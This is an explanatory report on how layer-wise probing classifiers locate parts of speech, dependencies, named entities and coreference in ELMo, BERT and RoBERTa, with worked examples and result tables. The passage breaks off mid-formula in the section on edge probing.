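# Where ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa hold syntax, named entities and sentiment: the evidence from layer-wise probing

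## The models, the annotation tasks and how a probe works

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict words in large amounts of unlabelled text. It processes a sentence in stages called layers, and each layer assigns every word a list of numbers, called a vector. The training text doesn't mark which words are nouns or which phrase is the subject of a verb. Probing tests whether the vectors carry such information anyway. A researcher takes the vectors from one layer, trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict a linguistic label from them, and checks how often the classifier is right on new sentences. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the label is easiest to recover.

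This report mainly covers ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, three models from 2018 and 2019. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off in July 2025, and found BERT in 180 of them and RoBERTa in 68. Their count excludes ELMo, which has an older design, but early probing studies regularly compared it with BERT.

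### From a sentence to vectors

Older word embeddings gave each word one fixed vector, so "film" had the same vector in "a film" and in "to film a scene". ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa produce contextual vectors, which depend on the sentence around the word.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). Its layer 0 computes a vector from a word's spelling alone, so even a word absent from the training text gets one. ELMo has two layers of LSTMs in each direction above layer 0. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state at each word. During training, the left-to-right LSTMs predict each word from the words before it, and the right-to-left LSTMs predict each word from the words after it. ELMo forms a word's layer 1 vector by joining the 512 numbers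 from the first left-to-right LSTM end to end with the 512 from the first right-to-left LSTM. Layer 2 works the same way. Every word therefore has three vectors, and in the upper two, half of the numbers reflect only the left context and the other half only the right.

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) combines left and right context at every transformer layer. These layers update all positions in the text at once. At each position, a layer computes weights over every position in the input, forms a weighted mix of the vectors at those positions, and passes the result through a small neural network. Layer 0 is the sum of vectors for the word itself, its position in the text, and which of two text segments it belongs to, so it has no information about neighbouring words.

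A network that sees the words on both sides of a position cannot train on ordinary next-word prediction, because the answer would be in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead select 15% of positions at random and train BERT to predict the original words there. They replace 80% of the selected words with a mask marker and 10% with a random word, and leave the other 10% unchanged. They don't mask every selected word because the marker never appears in the real text the model is later used on. BERT also trains on a second task, predicting whether one segment of text followed another in the source or came from elsewhere.

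Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture and fill-in task but used ten times as much text and dropped the task about consecutive segments. They drew a new random mask each time a sentence came up, whereas BERT's training had reused each mask about four times. They also enlarged the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,000 units and trained on batches of about 8,000 sequences instead of 256. Layer 9 of one model is in the same position as layer 9 of the other, so their layer profiles are easy to compare. But a difference between the profiles could come from any of these changes.

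| Model | Layers above layer 0 | Numbers per vector | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2, in each direction | 1,024 | about 30 million sentences, mostly news |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia (16 GB) |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | same as BERT-base |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1,024 | books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories (160 GB) |

BERT and RoBERTa split rarer words into pieces, each with its own vector, but a linguistic label belongs to the whole word. To represent a word, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, use the vector of its last piece, while *A Matter of Framing* (2020) uses the first. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, let the probe learn a weighted average over all the pieces in a span. Two studies of the same layer of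 the same model may therefore give their probes different inputs, which complicates comparisons between them.

### The labels

Probes learn from large collections of text that linguists and annotators have labeled by hand. The table shows each kind of label on one invented sentence: "Mary praised Disney because it made a wonderful film."

| Task | What the label gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
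| Part of speech | the grammatical class of a word | "praised" is a verb, "film" a noun |
| Constituent | the kind of phrase that a run of words forms | "a wonderful film" is a noun phrase |
| Dependency | the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, its head | "Disney" is the object of "praised" |
| Named entity | the type of thing a name refers to | "Mary" is a person, "Disney" an organisation |
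| Semantic role | the part a phrase plays in the event that a verb describes | "Mary" is the one who praises (ARG0), "Disney" the one praised (ARG1) |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it" do, "Mary" and "it" do not |
| Sentiment | how favourable the text is | the whole sentence is positive |

Several of these labels depend on context. "Film" can be a verb, and only the preceding "a wonderful" shows that it is a noun here. "Disney" could refer to Walt Disney, a person, if not for the later "it". Dependencies and semantic roles look alike in the example but can differ in other sentences. In "Disney was praised by Mary", "Disney" is the grammatical subject but is still the one praised.

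Studies also set the same task in easier and harder forms. For named entities, Tenney, Xia and colleagues give the probe the exact span of the name and ask only for its type. Liu, Gardner and colleagues have the probe go through the text word by word and find the names as well, which is harder, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. For dependencies, Liu, Gardner and colleagues test separately whether one given word is the head of another and, for pairs where it is, what the relation is called. In the first test, half the examples pair a word with a random word that is not its head, so guessing gets 50%.

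Sentiment differs from the other tasks because the label usually belongs to a whole sentence. A common dataset, which Peters and colleagues used to evaluate ELMo, contains film-review sentences rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. A probe therefore needs one vector for each sentence. In BERT, an obvious candidate is the vector of the special marker that opens every input, and *A Matter of Framing* uses it for its sentence-level task. However, Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector does not meaningfully represent the sentence until the model is trained further on a particular task. The usual alternative is to average the word vectors.

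Before pretrained models became standard, language-processing software commonly ran these analyses as a sequence of separate programs. A tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser used the tagged words to build constituents or dependencies, and further programs used the tags and the parse to classify names, assign semantic roles and link coreferring expressions. Errors in one program caused errors in later ones. If the tagger wrongly labelled "film" as a verb, the parser would try to attach a subject to it, and the role labeller would assign roles for an event that the sentence does not describe.

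*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compares the order of BERT's layers with the order of stages in a traditional pipeline, which it gives as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Sentiment is not among the stages. The comparison is loose, because each layer of BERT passes only vectors to the next, not tags or parses. A probing study can therefore test whether the labels become recoverable in the same order.

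### A probing experiment from start to finish

To find where BERT-base holds parts of speech, a researcher starts with sentences in which every word has a part-of-speech tag, and sets some of them aside for testing. BERT's weights stay frozen throughout. Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain that if the weights could change, training on the probing task might alter the network's representations to fit it, and the experiment would no longer describe the pretrained model.

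Next, the researcher runs every sentence through the frozen model and stores the vectors from one layer, say layer 6. Each word in the collection now comes with 768 numbers and a correct tag. On the training sentences, the researcher fits a classifier that predicts the tag from the numbers. The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied to networks for recognising images:

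*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the vector from the layer, *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and *b* holds one number per label. A label's score is the dot product of *h* and the label's row in *W*, plus the label's entry in *b*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

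As a small example, suppose the vector for "film" has two numbers instead of 768, *h* = (2, 1), and there are three labels.

| Label | Row of *W* | Entry in *b* | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.67 |
| Verb | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.24 |
| Adjective | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 = 0 | 0.09 |

The probe correctly predicts "noun". Training adjusts *W* and *b*, usually to minimise the average of −ln(*p*) across all the training words, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. For this word, −ln(0.67) is about 0.4, and it would be 0 if the probe gave "noun" a probability of 1. With three labels and BERT-base's 768-number vectors, the probe would have 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 adjustable numbers, compared with 110 million in BERT-base itself.

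For tasks about a pair of words, such as predicting how "Disney" relates to "praised", Liu, Gardner and colleagues join the two words' vectors end to end with a third, made by multiplying the two number by number. Some studies replace the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

The researcher then scores the probe on the sentences set aside. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, works well for parts of speech, where every word has a tag, but badly for names, because most words are not names. If 10 words out of 100 belong to names, a probe that always predicts "not a name" has 90% accuracy but finds none of the names.

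For such tasks researchers report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe marks 8 words as parts of names, and 6 of them are among the 10 such words in the text, its precision is 0.75 (6/8), its recall is 0.60 (6/10) and its F1 is 0.67. The probe that never marks a name has an F1 of 0. When a task has many labels, studies often use micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts for all labels before applying the formula, so frequent labels dominate the result.

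The researcher repeats the procedure with a new probe for each remaining layer, making 13 probes for BERT-base counting layer 0, and plots the scores against layer number. The resulting curve is the layer profile. Its starting point matters as much as its peak, because a probe on layer 0 can already do well by learning each word's usual tag, and only the rise above that score is due to context.

### Present, easy to extract, or used

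Researchers often take a probe's high score at some layer as support for one of three claims. The weakest is that the layer's vectors contain the information, a stronger one is that the information is easy to extract, and the strongest is that the model uses it to make its own predictions. Belinkov (2021, *Probing Classifiers*) observes that papers switch between terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them.

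Saying that a layer contains information about a sentence is a weak claim, because the layers below it must contain that information too. Alain and Bengio point to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *Z* is computed from *Y*, and *Y* from *X*, then *Z* cannot hold more information about *X* than *Y* does. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so a layer's vectors taken together can never hold more information about the sentence than layer 0 did. A probe's accuracy can still rise from layer to layer, because later layers can make the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this difference with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw computer code. The printout has at least as much information, but people can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

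When a probe reads single words, its scores can rise across layers for a second reason. The theorem covers all the vectors of a layer together, but a part-of-speech probe reads the vector of only one word. That vector can gain information at higher layers because each layer adds information from other positions. For example, BERT's vector for "film" contains nothing about "wonderful" at layer 0 but can at layer 1. A rising curve may therefore mean either that information has reached the word's position or that information already there has taken a form the probe can read. The curve alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

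Linear probes best support claims about how easily information can be extracted, because a linear probe can do so little on its own. But the score still depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. A large enough probe might compute the label on its own or memorise which words take which tags, and researchers have devised control tasks and description-length measures to deal with this. Liu, Gardner and colleagues note that a low score can mean either that the vector lacks the information or that the probe lacks the capacity to extract it.

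A probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use. Some researchers have argued that a linear probe tends to find features the network relies on, whereas a complex probe may construct features that the network never computes. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, but it does not show that the network uses the features they find. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the model, and that the probe's score does not involve the model's own predictions. A probe could identify "film" as a noun from BERT's vector for the word even if nothing in the later layers depends on that fact. To test whether BERT uses the information, researchers have to remove or alter it inside the network and see whether the words that BERT predicts change.

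## Separate classifiers for each layer of ELMo and BERT

The earliest layer-by-layer studies took a probe's best layer as the place where a model holds a given kind of information. The results suggested that ELMo holds syntax in lower layers than meaning, and researchers soon reported a similar order in BERT.

### ELMo and its deeper variants

In the paper that introduced ELMo, Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe on each LSTM layer to predict parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text. Accuracy was 97.3% at layer 1 and 96.8% at layer 2. The best dedicated tagger in their comparison reached 97.8%.

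They also tested word-sense disambiguation, which means choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. For example, "play" can be a move in baseball or a work for the theatre. They trained no classifier for this test. They averaged ELMo's vectors over all the examples of each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each new word the sense whose average was nearest to its vector. Here layer 2 did better, with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4 for layer 1. Always choosing the first sense in the dictionary scores 65.9.

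Peters and colleagues concluded that ELMo's lower layer represents syntax better and its upper layer represents meaning better. CoVe, an older two-layer LSTM trained to translate, had the same pattern on both tasks, so the pattern is not specific to ELMo's training. But ELMo's two layers differ by only half a point in tagging, and the upper layer does better in later experiments that correct for how much a probe can memorise.

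In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), Peters, Neumann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in deeper networks. They compared a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. The convolutional network computes each word's vector from a window of nearby words that widens with each layer. All three networks were trained on the same news text as ELMo. Like ELMo but unlike BERT, they have separate left-to-right and right-to-left halves.

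Tagging accuracy peaked near the bottom of all three networks, at layer 1 of the LSTM, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network. The peaks were between 97.2% and 97.4%.

To probe for constituents, Peters and colleagues represented each span of words by concatenating the vectors of its first and last words with the elementwise product and difference of those two vectors. A linear classifier labelled every possible span in the sentence separately, and a further step selected labels that fit together in one tree. The best layers reached an F1 of nearly 80, compared with 18.1 for GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings. In each network, the best layer for constituents was at or above the best layer for tagging.

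Coreference was best captured in still higher layers. The researchers took 904 sentences in which a pronoun refers to something earlier in the sentence. From the preceding nouns that matched the pronoun in number, they chose the one whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. They first subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun, because words in the same phrase have similar vectors whatever they refer to. Accuracy peaked near the top of each network, at 52% to 57%. Picking the first noun in the sentence that matches in number gets 47%, and a full coreference system of the time got 64%.

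These results are equally consistent with an order from syntax to meaning and an order by the distance between the relevant words. Neighbouring words are usually enough to identify a word's part of speech, but a phrase can extend over many words, and a pronoun may be far from the noun it refers to. Peters and colleagues explain the order of the three tasks by how much context each one needs.

Peters and colleagues also tested layer 0 on analogies, some of which depend on word form ("bird" is to "birds" as "goat" is to "goats") and others on knowledge of the world ("Athens" is to "Greece" as "Oslo" is to "Norway"). The LSTM's layer 0 solved 74% of the analogies about word form but only 12% of those about the world, while GloVe solved 78% and 79%. They conclude that layer 0 holds word form and little meaning. That describes the LSTM well but the transformer less well, since the transformer's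 layer 0 solved 49% of the analogies about the world.

### Linear probes on every layer of six models

Liu, Gardner and colleagues extended the comparison to BERT. They trained linear probes on every layer of six models: the original ELMo, the four-layer LSTM and six-layer transformer from *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, BERT-base, BERT-large, and the OpenAI transformer, a 12-layer model from 2018 that reads only from left to right. They used the same probes and data for every model, so the layer profiles can be compared directly.

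On the Penn Treebank, the best layer of ELMo reached a tagging accuracy of 97.26% and the best layer of BERT-base 96.95%. The OpenAI transformer reached only 93.82%, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to its lack of right-hand context. GloVe reached 90.49%, so a probe can tag about nine words in ten correctly without any context, and a contextual model can improve on that by less than ten percentage points.

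The next table gives the scores on the Penn Treebank for tagging and for the two dependency tests, arc prediction (recognising a word's head) and arc classification (naming the relation). The rows marked "all layers" come from a probe trained on a learned weighted average of all the layers.

| Model and layer | Part of speech | Arc prediction | Arc classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 93.31 | 78.27 | 82.05 |
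| ELMo, layer 1 | **97.26** | **89.04** | **96.13** |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.45 | 88.33 | 94.72 |
| ELMo, all layers | 97.19 | 89.30 | 95.81 |
| BERT-base, layer 0 | 89.99 | 83.00 | 83.47 |
| BERT-base, layer 1 | 93.80 | 83.66 | 86.92 |
| BERT-base, layer 2 | 95.76 | 84.00 | 91.90 |
| BERT-base, layer 3 | 96.08 | 84.12 | 92.80 |
| BERT-base, layer 4 | 96.57 | 85.50 | 93.91 |
| BERT-base, layer 5 | 96.68 | 86.67 | 94.87 |
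| BERT-base, layer 6 | **96.95** | 87.98 | 95.57 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 96.92 | 88.24 | 95.65 |
| BERT-base, layer 8 | 96.80 | 88.64 | **95.90** |
| BERT-base, layer 9 | 96.68 | **88.76** | 95.84 |
| BERT-base, layer 10 | 96.54 | 88.16 | 95.42 |
| BERT-base, layer 11 | 96.40 | 87.74 | 95.09 |
| BERT-base, layer 12 | 96.09 | 85.93 | 94.79 |
| BERT-base, all layers | 97.02 | 89.06 | 95.91 |

ELMo's layer 0 beats BERT's at tagging by more than three points, probably because ELMo builds it from a word's spelling, and English endings such as "-ly" and "-ed" are good clues to the part of speech. In arc prediction, BERT's layer 0 scores 83%, far above guessing, although it holds no context. It includes each word's position, so a probe can learn that an adjective just before a noun usually depends on that noun. ELMo's layer 0 has no positions and scores almost five points lower.

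In BERT-base the three tasks also improve at different depths. By layer 2, tagging has made 83% of its total gain over layer 0, arc classification 68% and arc prediction only 17%. Most of the gain in arc prediction comes between layers 4 and 8. Two tests of dependency syntax can therefore give quite different profiles for the same model. Arc classification probably improves earlier because the name of a relation often follows from the two words' parts of speech. If "wonderful" depends on "film", it is almost certainly as an adjective modifying a noun. Deciding whether "wonderful" depends on "film" or on some other noun requires information from more of the sentence.

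### Why the best layer differs between LSTMs and transformers

Liu and colleagues call a layer transferable if probes trained on it do well across many tasks. In the original ELMo, layer 1 is the most transferable and is the best single layer for 19 of the 21 scores they report. Averaged over nine tasks, it scores 79.1, compared with 77.7 for layer 2 and 64.4 for layer 0. This advantage comes from training. When they gave the same network random weights, both LSTM layers averaged about 39, compared with 52 for layer 0.

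Transformers have no single best layer. In BERT-base the 21 scores peak anywhere from layer 6 to 11, and in BERT-large from layer 13 to 21. Researchers usually call these the middle layers, though nearly all are in the upper half of the network.

Liu and colleagues propose a trade-off as the explanation. Because a vector has a fixed size and a network's last layers have to prepare to predict a word, those layers have less room for general information about the sentence. To test this, they froze each layer of the ELMo variants and trained a new classifier on it to predict the neighbouring words. In the LSTMs, higher layers were generally better at this, and the layers that predicted words best tended to do worst on the linguistic tasks. In the transformer variant, the top layer also predicted words best, but the layers below it followed no steady trend.

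They could not run this experiment on BERT because nobody had released its pretraining code, so for BERT the explanation is an extrapolation. BERT-large's scores do fit it. Arc prediction rises from 82.2% at layer 0 to 89.6% at layer 17, then falls to 83.2% at layer 24. The drop in BERT-base is much smaller.

The results for ELMo also cast doubt on the proposal by Peters and colleagues that meaning sits in a higher layer than syntax. Layer 1 scores 93.3% at classifying semantic dependencies, which link words by their roles in an event, and layer 2 scores 90.2%, though layer 2 should do better on tasks about meaning if the proposal is right. Layer 2 does better on only one task, identifying the role that a preposition marks, by 1.3 points.

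The two groups got opposite results for coreference from the same four-layer LSTM. Peters and colleagues found the highest accuracy near the top. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and its accuracy fell at every layer, from 73.6% at layer 0 to 68.4% at layer 4. The difference probably comes from the examples each group tested. Peters and colleagues used only pronouns, whose form indicates little about what they refer to. Liu and colleagues included other expressions, which a probe can often match by the words alone, as when a text repeats a name. GloVe scored 73.0% on their version, so most of what the probe learned needed no context.

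Linear probes can also underestimate how much information a layer holds. One of the hardest tasks in Liu and colleagues' study was to name the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. On ELMo's best layer, a linear probe scored 67.5%. Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units to the probe raised this to 78.8%, so the vectors held information that the linear probe could not extract. A probe of about the same size that first ran its own small LSTM over the sentence reached 85.0%. Because that probe could use other words' vectors, its higher score suggests that a word's own vector lacked some of the information the task needs.

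### Ten sentence-level tasks on BERT-base

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed whole sentences in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, whereas Liu and colleagues probed words and pairs of words. They concluded that BERT's lowest layers hold surface information, the middle layers syntax and the top layers meaning, which became one of the best-known summaries of BERT's layers.

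Jawahar and colleagues used ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) had designed, in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, to test whether one vector can represent a sentence. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from books. Surface tasks require only the words themselves, while syntactic tasks depend on word order or the parse tree. Semantic tasks also require some understanding of what the sentence describes. Jawahar and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector of the marker at the start of BERT's input, and trained a separate classifier on this vector at each of BERT-base's 12 contextual layers.

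| Task | What the probe predicts | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | which of six length bands | surface | 93.9 | 3 (96.2) | 69.5 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | surface | 24.9 | 4 (69.8) | 49.1 |
| Tree depth | how many levels the parse tree has | syntactic | 35.9 | 6 (41.3) | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree | syntactic | 63.6 | 7 (84.1) | 76.5 |
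| Word order | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | syntactic | 50.3 | 9 (87.0) | 86.4 |
| Tense | the tense of the main verb | semantic | 82.2 | 9 (90.0) | 89.5 |
| Subject number | whether the subject is singular or plural | semantic | 77.6 | 6 (88.1) | 84.0 |
| Object number | whether the object is singular or plural | semantic | 76.7 | 7 (82.2) | 78.7 |
| Odd word | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | semantic | 49.9 | 12 (65.2) | 65.2 |
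| Clause order | whether two joined clauses have changed places | semantic | 53.9 | 9 (78.7) | 74.9 |

The surface tasks do peak lowest, at layers 3 and 4, but the rest of the summary has much weaker support. Only one of the five semantic tasks, spotting the odd word, peaks at the top. The other four peak between layers 6 and 9, the same range as the three syntactic tasks. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, calls the conclusion of Jawahar and colleagues "surprising" for this reason. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn used a statistical test and likewise found only a weak relation between task group and depth once they left out the surface tasks.

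The grouping is open to dispute. Conneau and colleagues classed tense and number as semantic, but called the boundary between syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". A probe can also do well on these tasks without finding the main clause. In 95% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, and a simple classifier that uses only which words occur scores 78%. Moving tense and number to the syntactic group would leave only two semantic tasks, one peaking at layer 12 and the other at layer 9, the same layer as word order.

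The profiles also depend on which vector is probed. At layer 0 the opening marker is the same for every sentence, so whatever a probe finds in it at later layers must have come from other positions. In the word content task, for example, the words are fully available at their own positions at layer 0, but the probe on the marker scores only 25% at layer 1 and doesn't reach 70% until layer 4. Its peak shows when the marker has collected the words, but is little evidence of where BERT holds them.

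Jawahar and colleagues repeated every test on a copy of BERT with random weights, to separate what training adds from what the architecture provides. Training makes the upper layers worse at predicting sentence length. At layer 12, the random network scores about 91% and the trained one 70%. For other tasks, subtracting the random network's score can move the best layer from the middle of the network towards the top. Accuracy on subject number is highest at layer 6, but the trained network's advantage over the random one is largest at layer 9. For top constituents, the best layer moves from 7 to 9 or 10.

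Jawahar and colleagues' test of subject-verb agreement gives stronger evidence that depth matters. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although the singular "cabinet" is closer to it. They masked the verb and trained a probe on the vector at its position to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They sorted the sentences by the number of misleading nouns like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb.

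| Layer | No misleading noun | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

With no misleading noun, the scores hardly vary above layer 4. With two, layer 8 scores more than 35 points higher than layer 1, so easy sentences can hide most of the difference between layers. The layer 1 probe gets only 23% of the sentences with two misleading nouns right, while guessing would get about half, which means it usually follows the nearer nouns. Even at its best layer, the probe scores below 50% when there are four misleading nouns.

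Jawahar and colleagues also tested short phrases, such as noun and verb groups, and the lowest layers scored best. They sorted the vectors of 3,000 phrases into ten clusters without using labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the phrase types on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was 0.38 at layer 1 and below 0.2 from layer 7 upwards. But when Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to find phrases in the same dataset, accuracy rose from 76% at layer 1 to a peak of 93% at layer 7. The two results are compatible because clustering depends on the largest differences between vectors, whatever they represent, while a trained probe can use a few relevant directions and ignore the rest. Phrase type seems to dominate the vectors in BERT's lowest layers and to become one feature among many higher up, where a probe can still recover it.

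### What a peak leaves out

Many of these profiles are nearly flat around their peaks. For tagging with BERT-base, layers 5 to 9 lie within 0.3 points of each other. The two measurements of ELMo's layer 2 differ by more than that, although both used linear probes on the same treebank. Peters and colleagues report 96.8%, and Liu and colleagues report 96.45%. Niu and colleagues make the same point about tense in the results of Jawahar and colleagues, where no two layers from 6 to 11 differ by more than 0.3 points. With 10,000 test sentences and an accuracy of 90%, the choice of sentences alone gives each score a standard error of 0.3 points. Testing every layer on the same sentences makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but not precise enough to place tense at layer 9.

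The best layer can also change with the data. On a second treebank, made of web text, BERT-base's tagging accuracy peaks at layer 8 instead of layer 6. Large differences, such as the drop in BERT-large's last layers or the weakness of layer 1 on agreement, are much more reliable evidence than which layer scores highest.

A peak also doesn't show where a model gains the information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured how much each layer improves on the one below it. They separated words that carry their most frequent tag from words that do not, such as "film" used as a verb. In English BERT, accuracy on the unusual tags peaked at layer 7, but the largest single improvement came at layer 1. When the probe had to locate a word's head, accuracy peaked at layer 5, and the largest improvement again came at layer 1. On this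 view, the middle layers mostly make small refinements to information already present in the first layers. But the size of the early jump depends on the task. In the arc prediction scores of Liu and colleagues, layer 1 adds only 0.7 points and layer 4 adds 1.4.

Finally, a probe on one layer misses information that is spread across several. Two layers may each score 94% but make different mistakes, so a probe on both could do better than a probe on either. Liu and colleagues found that, in the transformers, a weighted average of all layers beat the best single layer on most tasks. For BERT-base the gains are small, from 96.95% to 97.02% in tagging and from 88.8% to 89.1% in arc prediction. They are much larger for the transformer version of ELMo, where a probe on the best single layer classifies 94.1% of dependencies correctly and a probe on the weighted average 96.4%, which removes well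 over a third of the errors.

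## Probes that combine layers and the pipeline order in BERT

A probe on a weighted average of all the layers can use information from any of them, but its score does not show which layers it relied on. In the first of two 2019 papers, Tenney and colleagues measured how much ELMo and BERT add to what a probe can learn from the words alone. In the second, they introduced two ways to trace that gain to particular layers. The claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a classical pipeline comes from this second paper.

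### Edge probing

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues converted tasks as different as tagging and coreference to one format, called edge probing, so that they could compare them. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans of words in it, and the correct labels. Labelling parts of speech, constituents and named entities requires one span, while the other tasks require two, such as a word and its head. An edge is a link between two points in a graph, and a parse tree can be treated as a list of labelled edges, which a probe can predict one at a time.

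The probe receives only the vectors inside its spans. If the spans are "Mary" and "praised" in "Mary praised Disney because it made a wonderful film", the probe does not receive the vector for "Disney". It can use the rest of the sentence only if the vectors for "Mary" and "praised" already contain information about it.

The probe first shrinks each vector with a learned matrix. It then turns each span into a single vector by taking a learned weighted average over the words in it. If there are two spans, it joins their vectors end to end. A small two-layer neural network gives each label its own probability. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, so an example can have several labels. Because the probe isn't linear, its scores are weaker evidence than a linear probe's that information is easy to extract.

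Six of the eight tasks cover parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The seventh, semantic proto-roles, replaces a single role with a list of properties, such as that Mary is aware of the pushing in "Mary pushed John". The eighth, relation classification, is to identify how two things are related in the world, for instance whether one caused the other.

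For coreference, Tenney and colleagues added a small second dataset of hard-to-resolve pronouns in the style of the Winograd schema, a test of common-sense reasoning. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader can't tell from grammar alone whether "they" means the characters or the audiences.

### How much context adds

As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on layer 0 alone. The table compares its F1 with that of a probe on a learned mixture of all layers. "Errors removed" is the F1 gained by using all layers, divided by the gap between the layer 0 score and 100.

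| Task | ELMo, layer 0 | ELMo, all layers | Errors removed | BERT-large, layer 0 | BERT-large, all layers | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 50% | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 62% | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
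| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 35% | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Hard pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | none | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Proto-roles, news text | 80.1 | 84.8 | 24% | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, web text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 6% | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50% | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

ELMo averages 84.4 across the tasks, BERT-base 86.3 and BERT-large 87.3. Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps more with syntax than with meaning. In ELMo, context removes 69% of the errors on dependencies but at most 24% of those on proto-roles, and it doesn't help with the hard pronouns.

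The results on semantic roles and relations support this conclusion, though they seem to contradict it at first. ELMo gains 19.0 points on core roles, such as who praised and who was praised, which are closely tied to subject and object. It gains only 8.8 points on other roles, such as purpose and cause, from almost the same starting score. For relations, a single word often gives the answer, as when "caused" anywhere in the sentence suggests cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the layer 0 probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, the probe recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain on relations.

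The conclusion fits BERT less well. BERT-large removes 65% of the errors on coreference, about the same share as on semantic roles and a larger share than on constituents. Its score on the hard pronouns adds little evidence because the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

Some of the benefit of context comes from the architecture alone. Tenney and colleagues built a randomised ELMo, which keeps the trained layer 0 but has random weights in the layers above it. This model beat layer 0 alone, because even random weights mix some information about neighbouring words into each vector. The trained weights account for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over layer 0.

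Much of the improvement also comes from nearby words. Giving the layer 0 probe one word on each side closed 72% of the gap to the full ELMo, and two words closed 79%. The probe with two words on each side matched ELMo on constituents. It fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and the less syntactic roles, so ELMo's smaller gains on these tasks come mostly from more distant words.

For BERT-large, a probe on the top layer joined to layer 0 averages 84.2, while a probe on the mixture of all layers averages 87.3. Lower layers must therefore provide something that the top layer has lost or made harder to extract.

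### Centre of gravity and expected layer

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues used the same eight tasks to find out which layers provide it. For BERT-base, the probe's input for each word is

*h* = γ(*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*₁₂*h*₁₂)

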